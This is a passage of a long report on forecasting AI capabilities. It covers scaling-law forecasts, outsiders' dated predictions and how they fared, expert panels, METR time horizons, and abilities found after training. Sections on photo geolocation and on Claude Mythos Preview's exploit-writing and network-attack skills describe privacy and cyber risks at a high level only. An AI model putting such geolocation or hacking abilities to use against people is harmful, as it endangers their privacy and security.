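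Without settling the argument over the word "emergent", a forecaster can ask whether small models give a measurable signal and whether anyone knows how to convert it into the score people care about. In arithmetic, small models do give a signal if the test has enough questions. For exact-match answers, p^L is a rough conversion, although it falsely assumes that errors are independent. Multiple-choice questions have no such formula because the wrong options interfere. This also explains why a smoother metric doesn't guarantee predictable scores. Three researchers recommended the Brier score in 2023 as a cure for sharp jumps, but in 2024 they and their colleagues found that it didn't restore the connection with compute.

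The thresholds also differ between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two older models with 137 and 175 billion parameters did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. A developer relying on the older models' thresholds would therefore have expected these abilities to require a larger model than they did.

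### Averages over many tasks and Meta's forecast for Llama 3

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on a single task can be hard to predict but that an average over dozens of varied benchmarks follows a clearer trend, according to a summary by Schaeffer and colleagues. Such an average can help a developer decide whether a larger run is worth the money. It is much less useful for forecasting one dangerous ability, because a sharp rise on one benchmark out of fifty hardly moves the average.

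*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast a single benchmark score for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Before training it, Meta's engineers trained many small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. At each level of compute they tried several model sizes, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size for that amount of compute. They then used these best-sized models to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge.

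Meta's engineers first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on the benchmark's right answers, which is the part of Schaeffer and colleagues' chain that compute predicts well. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy. The small models' results did not cover the upper part of the curve, so the engineers added results from Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. To make the forecast, they used the line to predict the loss from the planned compute, and the curve to predict the accuracy from that loss.

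Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the final result. The large run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small one, which Meta describes as four orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied ARC Challenge, and found that scores on most individual questions stopped following compute closely once the calculation included the answer options. The two results are compatible because Meta predicted the average over the whole test and took the relation between loss and accuracy from real models instead of deriving it.

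Meta's evidence has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's for GPT-4. Meta reported the forecast together with the result, gave no date for the forecast, and showed only one benchmark as an example. The text does not give the size of the error. The S-shaped curve can also hide mistakes, because it is nearly flat when a model is close to the maximum score on a test. A large error in the predicted loss then barely changes the predicted accuracy.

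Meta did, however, use the small runs to help make decisions before the large one. Extrapolating from them suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters. It also used small models to choose the mixture of web text, code and mathematics in the training data.

Meta tested "annealing", a final phase of training on a small amount of high-quality data, on models of two sizes. During this phase, the engineers gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the model. When they used the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks as the data, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta concluded that the large model was already strong enough not to need training on those kinds of problem. A forecaster who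 had added the small model's gain to the large model's expected score would have overestimated the large model's score.

### The best score that a compute budget can buy

Llama 3's forecast concerned pretraining, but by 2026 much of a model's ability came from post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how high a score a model could reach after the usual post-training, given the compute spent on pretraining.

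They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, all released between 2022 and 2026, on six benchmarks. Many of these are different post-trained versions of the same pretrained model, and their scores vary widely. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignored the average and estimated an upper boundary, the score that only 2% of models with a given compute exceed. They call this kind of planning "prescriptive scaling". For each benchmark, the boundary is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute:

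boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the level for very small models, H is the total possible rise, and a and β set where and how steeply the rise happens. Under this formula, the boundary cannot fall as compute grows.

To test whether a boundary lasts, they divided the models into four consecutive periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If the boundary still holds, close to 98% of the newer models should fall below it.

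| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated attainable accuracy at 10^24 operations | Did the boundary hold for the next period's models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Hard tasks selected from BIG-Bench | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 54% | No, newer models rose above it |
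| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

On the four tests marked "Yes", the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Compute explains only part of this accuracy. Averaged over all six tests, the share was off by 2.2 points for the S-shaped boundary and by 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute.

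Mathematics is the important exception. In a separate analysis that included model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach 3% on MATH Level 5 at the start of their data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, so the 54% in the table was probably already out of date for the newest models. Even a forecaster in 2022 who knew exactly how much compute a future model would use would have badly misjudged its mathematics scores.

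The difference between the tests probably comes from post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Forecasts from pretraining compute should therefore work better for knowledge than for reasoning or instruction following.

A more serious limitation for forecasting frontier models is that Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary across time only where the compute ranges of old and new models overlapped, to avoid extrapolating. These tests show that a boundary can stay valid for later models within that range, but a developer planning the largest run so far needs to know whether it holds beyond it. The boundary also describes the best of many attempts, so one developer's single attempt may fall well short of it. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of architecture or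 training recipe could raise the boundary without any change in compute.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a forecast of its own, since pretraining loss doesn't reflect it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula for it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems rises along an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning continues:

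R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the success rate before it starts. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Unlike a scaling law for loss, this one has a ceiling that the developer may be able to raise by changing the training method. The approach was used to predict the results of a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

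A developer can fit the curve to short runs or to the beginning of a long one, but the ceiling is difficult to estimate before the curve starts to flatten. Suppose two training methods start from the same model, which solves 20% of the problems, and B is 1 for both. The first method has a ceiling of 80% and an M of 10 units of compute, and the second has a ceiling of 50% and an M of 4.5 units. After one unit, both models solve about 25% of the problems. After two, they solve 30% and 29%, a difference that noise could easily hide. After a hundred, they solve 75% and 49%.

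The formula describes the progress of one pretrained model on one kind of problem, and Khatri and colleagues worked mainly with mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A developer who changes the pretrained model has to measure R₀, A, M and B again. To forecast a frontier model's final score from this curve before pretraining, the developer would therefore also have to predict how the new model will respond to reinforcement learning. Smaller models may be as poor a guide to that as they were to the benefit of annealing in Llama 3.

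## Forecasts by outsiders and how they turned out

People outside the AI companies can't train a series of small models and extrapolate to a large one, so they work from what developers publish, mostly the scores and release dates of finished models. Several have nevertheless published dated forecasts that anyone can now check against the results.

### A forecast of GPT-4 from public information

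*GPT-4 Predictions* appeared on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August, but the forecast's author had seen no results and had to estimate even how much compute OpenAI had used.

He started from the hardware. He assumed 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors, running for one to six months, which gave a middle estimate of 5.63 × 10^24 operations. To divide this between parameters and training text, he used a 2022 study by DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. He settled on 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as GPT-3. The Chinchilla paper also gave a formula for the loss:

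L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that DeepMind fitted, including E, the floor on the loss, which is 1.69. For GPT-4, the N term adds about 0.06 and the D term about 0.12, for a predicted loss of 1.87. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00. He kept N the same for both models, so the whole improvement comes from the extra text.

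Finally, he converted loss into a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, by drawing a straight line through the results of five older models. The line was a rough guide. The formula gives DeepMind's Gopher a loss only 0.009 lower than GPT-3's, but Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The forecast for GPT-4 in the post is now 78.9%, though his *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* quotes it as 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

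The author called this forecast fairly accurate, with an error of 8.1%. A commenter objected that the author had predicted 20.6% wrong answers when GPT-4 gave 13.6%, which is about 50% more mistakes than it made. The commenter's measure is better for a score this close to 100%. Still, the forecast missed by 7 points, while assuming no progress from the previous record of 75.2% would have missed by 11.

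Most of the error may come from the author's compute estimate. The research group Epoch AI later put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, four times his figure. The entry in his table closest to Epoch's estimate is a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. His formula gives that model a loss of 1.83, and at that loss his line gives an MMLU score of about 87%, almost exactly what GPT-4 got. This is a calculation in hindsight on a single benchmark, and the line can't hold at much lower losses, since it reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77. But the result suggests that a better compute estimate would have helped him more than a better method.

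His claim to have predicted the loss well is weaker. He compared his forecast of 1.87 with a "true" value of 1.85, but he had inferred that value from GPT-4's MMLU score and estimated compute. The only loss OpenAI had published was about 1.2 bits per word on its own code. He converted this to 1.73 in the units of his formula, but the correct conversion is 0.83. A loss on code also can't test a forecast for ordinary text.

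He also expected GPT-4 to be text-only, as Sam Altman had said it would be, but it accepts images too. He said his MMLU forecast was too low partly because he had assumed no significant algorithmic advances.

### Predicting one score from others

Even accurate compute figures can give misleading forecasts when the models come from different developers. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations to train and scored 31% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Alibaba's Qwen-14B took about 2.5 × 10^23 and scored 68%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore replaced compute with a measure of what a model can already do.

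They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family, the first combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute.

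To predict the score on some other task, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

score ≈ h · σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three measures, and w₁, w₂, w₃ and α are numbers fitted separately for each task. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and h, between 0.8 and 1, allows for a maximum below 100%.

In most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then checked it on 30 larger ones. The tasks included several that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curve predicted where the larger models would start to do well, and was much more accurate than a curve based on compute. For arithmetic, the usual cutoff left so many nearly perfect models in the fitting set that prediction was trivial,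 so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. They also predicted scores on two benchmarks for agents, models that take many actions in a row to complete a task. But they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so these two tests are weak evidence.

Besides these backtests, Ruan and colleagues tested their formulas on newer models. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and committed to checking them four months later. By 1 September, 20 new models from eight families were available, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas gave reasonable forecasts for the new models and were again more accurate than forecasts based on compute. Because the formulas were public before those models existed, this is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for its GPT-4 predictions.

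The forecasters described their registered forecast for grade-school mathematics with ordinary prompting as "a bit off", although their forecasts with step-by-step reasoning were more accurate. In a separate holdout test, the curve did not match the trend on transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the standard benchmarks measures a similar skill. On BIG-Bench Hard, compute also predicted scores reasonably well, probably because the score averages over many tasks, but it failed for Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text.

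The formula's main limitation for forecasting is that it needs a model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. A developer could use it to estimate the result of an expensive test from cheap ones, but not to decide whether to begin a training run.

### From a release date to agent benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation by starting from the calendar. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), the organization's page on the work, is dated 24 February 2025. The method has three steps:

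1. Take the models that were the best available when they came out, and fit a straight line relating their release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena. On this website, users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve relating Elo ratings to scores on a benchmark, using all models with both.
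3. Read off the rating that the line gives for a future date, and convert it into a score with the curve.

They compared six versions of this approach on 38 models. Using Elo as an intermediate step gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 points when they predicted the score from the date alone and 11.9 from compute alone. A measure like Ruan and colleagues' did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but they chose Elo because nearly every frontier model has a rating. They chose dates over compute because developers no longer publish compute figures for most such models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gave little evidence about a forecast almost a year ahead.

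They then forecast AI performance in January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and Cybench consists of hacking exercises. RE-Bench measures machine-learning research engineering on a scale where a human expert scores 1.

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for most benchmarks because results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For this benchmark, they forecast scores of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation.

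Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025, so the strong-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high. The weak-elicitation forecast was too low. By January 2026, the best models had passed 70% in the benchmark maintainers' own ranking, which uses a minimal scaffold with only a command line.

The 6-point error is smaller than the uncertainty in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly might therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training,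 which would raise their scores. Both faults make it hard to say whether software ability grew more slowly than the forecast implied.

The Cybench forecasts, by contrast, were too low. They were 55% and 66%, and Anthropic reported about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that the two forecasts were unusually close together, and suggested that few people had yet worked hard on eliciting good performance. Their strong-elicitation forecast was therefore extrapolated from results that weren't very strong.

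The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73, based on eight models' scores from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A fair check would need the same tasks and similarly little effort to draw out the model's abilities. A score of 1 was expected around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would fit it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar pattern in a separate survey. The median forecast for 2025 was about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents seem to have based their Cybench forecasts on the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its existing trend. The results used to judge forecasts can also change. After publication, Epoch AI changed the recorded result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%,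 a correction larger than many forecast errors.

### Expert panels and time horizons

Some forecasters rely on judgment instead of a formula. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI model would have reached by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. They expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The predictions he registered in 2022 for the following year were notably more accurate.

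Later panels have also tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. The institute now runs a recurring panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert forecast was 14%, while models reached 33%.

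Forecasts vary widely around the median. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect at least 60% on the same test by 2030. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, has also complained that the institute's summary of one round gave a different impression from the full report.

A percentage score stops being informative once models get close to 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve like this one:

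P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how fast the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. These hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and the model may finish much faster.

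METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50% time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The two models came out nine months apart, which implies a doubling time of a little under four months. These figures predate a correction that reduced recent values by up to 20%.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters lowered their estimates of this doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. They cited a revised METR trend, new models that continued it, and further analysis of older data. Progress on agentic coding had been faster than they expected. The difference adds up over repeated doublings. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which is 12 months if each takes 4 months and 16.5 if each takes 5.5.

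The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% horizon look cautious by comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in 2026 expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. If the 80% horizon was one hour at the start of 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours a year later. An expert who says 2030 therefore expects the trend to slow sharply, or does not believe that it measures what it seems to.

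Scoring these forecasts could be difficult. With β = 1, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 32 hours, and METR says its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR would need harder tasks, and changing the tasks could change the results for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Which way the errors lean

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
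| Steinhardt's forecasters (2021): MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | 37 points too low |
| *GPT-4 Predictions*: MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% | 7 points too low |
| *GPT-4 Predictions*: training compute | 5.6 × 10^24 | About 2.2 × 10^25 (estimate) | About four times too low |
| Ruan and colleagues: 20 later models, from their other scores | Registered curves | Reasonable fit, better than compute | Off for mathematics with ordinary prompting |
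| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 81% | 6 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, weak elicitation | 54% | Over 70% on a similar scaffold | At least 16 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues: Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | About 82% | About 16 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues: RE-Bench | 0.73 | No like-for-like result | Not scored |
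| Survey scored by Epoch AI: Cybench in 2025 | Survey median | 20 points above the median | 20 points too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute: LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | 33% | 19 points too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute: eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 2030 (experts) | Pending | Not scored |

Most of the errors were underestimates, and these were larger than the one overestimate. That overestimate, for SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation, was close to the top of a faulty benchmark, where a large underestimate was impossible. Forecasts based on a fitted trend did better than most of those based on judgment, although the two groups covered different benchmarks.

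These cases aren't independent, so the table is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks. Several forecasts date from around the time developers started relying on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, and that one change would make them all too low. Forecasters also choose benchmarks on which models are still doing badly, so the sample is skewed toward tests with the most room for a surprise.

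Forecasters can also overestimate progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lowered its author's probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, because of what the year's models had shown. But a later post on the blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 all exceeded its author's expectations. A forecaster who always adjusted upward by a fixed amount to correct for underestimation would have been wrong in the middle of 2025 and right by early 2026.

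### What outsiders lack

Outsiders' most obvious disadvantage is not knowing how much compute a model will be trained with. *GPT-4 Predictions* was off by a factor of four on GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI knew exactly. Release dates are a workable substitute only because the compute and algorithms behind the best models have improved fairly steadily. Forecasts based on dates alone can't distinguish two models released in the same week, or account for a company that spends ten times as much as usual on a training run.

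Outsiders also lack small runs that use the new model's data and training method. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts depended on such runs. Ruan and colleagues had to combine models from many developers and use benchmark scores to account for the differences between them. If a developer improves its data, it can see the gain in its small runs before the large run begins, but outsiders cannot see it until a finished model comes out.

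Post-training plans may now be the biggest gap in what outsiders know. Pimpale and colleagues knew about OpenAI's o1 and warned that models trained to use more computation while answering could make their forecasts too low. But their data included only one scaffold that used o1, and all the other results came from models without this ability, according to Apollo Research. They could see that the trend might break but could not estimate by how much. A developer planning a model at that time would have known how much reinforcement learning it intended to do and on which kinds of task.

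## Capabilities found only after training or release

A forecaster has to choose in advance what to predict. People have found some important abilities only by experimenting with finished models, either because few had looked for them or because someone thought of a better way to bring them out.

### Step-by-step reasoning in existing models

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large language models could solve far more math problems than their test scores had suggested, without further training. They changed only the prompt. Testers usually put a few example questions with their answers before the question they want the model to solve. Wei and colleagues added the steps leading to each answer. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The plain version gives only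 the answer, 11, while the worked version also shows that 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the plain example and 9, the correct number, after the worked one.

They wrote eight such examples and tried them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K score, plain examples | GSM8K score, worked examples |
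| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The researchers guessed the sizes of the GPT-3 models. OpenAI had described the original GPT-3 in 2020, more than a year and a half before this work, but the version in the table had been trained further, so the original might have gained less. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and the PaLM scores come from a later revision of the paper.

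Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the gain. Having the model write only the equation before its answer hardly improved its GSM8K score. Having it print a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it the same amount of extra computation, made no difference, and neither did having it write the reasoning after the answer. The improvement depended on the model writing out the steps in words before it answered.

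Researchers had tried intermediate steps before. Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 study that trained models from scratch to explain their solutions to math problems, and a 2021 study that fine-tuned an existing model to do so. Another group had used "scratchpads" for intermediate calculations, mostly on computer programs. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), that group tried both fine-tuning and examples in the prompt. These experiments were not forecasts, but they gave careful readers reason to expect that written steps would help. Wei and colleagues added the finding that a large general-purpose model needed only eight examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes later work in which the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough without any examples.

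Forecasting from small models would have failed here. PaLM's scores with plain examples rose slowly with size. If they had kept rising at the same rate, a score of 57% would have required a model about forty times as large as the biggest PaLM. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests how wrong a forecast based on plain examples would have been. Knowing about worked examples would not have helped either, because they lowered the scores of the smallest models, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. A developer who tried them on a series of small models might have concluded that they were useless.

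The result also depended on who wrote the examples. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the model scored 99.6% with one author's examples, 71.4% with another's, and 50% with standard prompting. In an early experiment on reversing a five-item list, two of the authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If the third author had not tried, the researchers would have recorded that the model could not reverse a list. They concluded that standard prompting gives "only a lower bound" on what a model can do.

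### Photographs that ChatGPT could locate

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The next day the technology site BGR (2025) reported that users were discovering that ChatGPT's newest models could tell where a photo was taken. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) describes a test a day later on eight pictures, in which the photography site's writers counted five correct answers. They seem to have included a guess in Athens that was a mile off, but they marked as wrong one in Prague that was twelve minutes' walk from the right place. The results of small tests like this depend heavily on what the testers accept as correct. The writers also noticed that ChatGPT was just as confident when it was wrong.

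A more careful comparison used GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes five rounds between o3 and a player ranked just below the game's top division. The model made the better guess in only two rounds but narrowly won on points because those guesses were so close to the true locations. The player also put false GPS coordinates in some image files, and o3 detected that they did not match the scenery, which makes it less likely that the model was just reading location data from the files.

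OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests of whether the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, which finished training in 2022, could identify a city from a photo. OpenAI warned that people could use this ability to find someone who did not want to be found, but it judged the risk to be limited because the model usually could not identify a location more precisely than the city.

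It isn't clear how much better o3 is than earlier models at guessing where a photo was taken. *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an article on the Brazilian site Manual do Usuário, reports that TechCrunch found o3 not much better than the older GPT-4o. If so, many users were noticing an old ability for the first time. The article adds that an example in OpenAI's announcement seems to have started the craze for using o3 this way. But o3's new ability to crop and transform images and search the web while it reasons, described in its system card (OpenAI, 2025), would help with the task, since it can enlarge a shop sign and look up the name.

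Researchers then measured the privacy risk more closely. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), posted the same month, they objected that earlier studies had mostly measured how well models locate images and had not treated privacy leaks as a security problem. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes a test on 50 private selfies in which o3 did much better than non-experts.

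How well models locate photos also depends on what else the user provides. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on a benchmark of Korean locations, and the best model placed only 3.5% of images within 100 meters of the right spot. With captions containing explicit clues, the strongest models placed more than 45% within a kilometer, and the share a Llama model placed within 20 kilometers rose from 28% to 83%. Someone who tested only the images would have greatly underestimated what a stalker could learn from a complete social media post.

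By October 2026, OpenAI's reassurance about city-level guesses no longer held. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested an attack called GeoTrace on two commercial models. Gemini-3-Flash placed about 26% of ordinary images within a kilometer of their true location, and GPT-5-mini placed about 17%. The studies used different images, so their figures can't be compared to show a trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

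Anthropic changed its release plans for Claude Mythos Preview because of hacking skills it found in the model before any public release. In *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), the company announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to a group of technology companies and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

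After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that makes use of the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to write exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. They were most worried that, in internal testing, the model could combine several small exploits into a complete attack.

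Rathod (2026), a blogger, quotes Anthropic's security researchers as describing these skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and says that Anthropic did not explicitly train for them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the broader claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Even if that is right, training data with large amounts of public code almost certainly includes many security fixes and descriptions of the flaws they repair.

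A company can also expect an ability that it didn't train for. *Project Glasswing* describes what Anthropic observed in the model but contains no earlier prediction. Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of the details of software flaws that developers had not yet fixed, which is a form of pre-registration. It could have recorded a forecast of the model's abilities the same way.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had been tracking these skills since 2023. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that they were doubling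 every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. Over the five months from November to April, the eight-month estimate implies growth of about 54%, and the 4.7-month estimate implies slightly more than a doubling.

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from beginning to end, which it did in some of its attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-protected system.

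Some skeptics think that Anthropic exaggerated. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. If they are right about the benchmarks, that suggests the ability came from progress by several developers rather than something peculiar to one model, which would make it easier to forecast.

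### How much elicitation can add to a finished model

A simple formula shows why a finished model's best score can keep rising. Let s(M, e) be the score of model M with elicitation method e, and let E(t) be the set of methods that people know at time t. The best score that anyone can get from the model is then

S(M, t) = the largest s(M, e) for any e in E(t)

The best performance people can get from a finished model can rise for years after training as they invent new prompts and tools. It cannot fall, because the model stays the same and the earlier methods still work. Developers can make a model refuse certain requests, which limits what ordinary users can do with it, but a good forecast should cover what the model could do without those refusals.

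Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure these gains. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into training compute. If an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and reaching that score without the enhancement would take compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

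Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and math. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on these benchmarks by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training.

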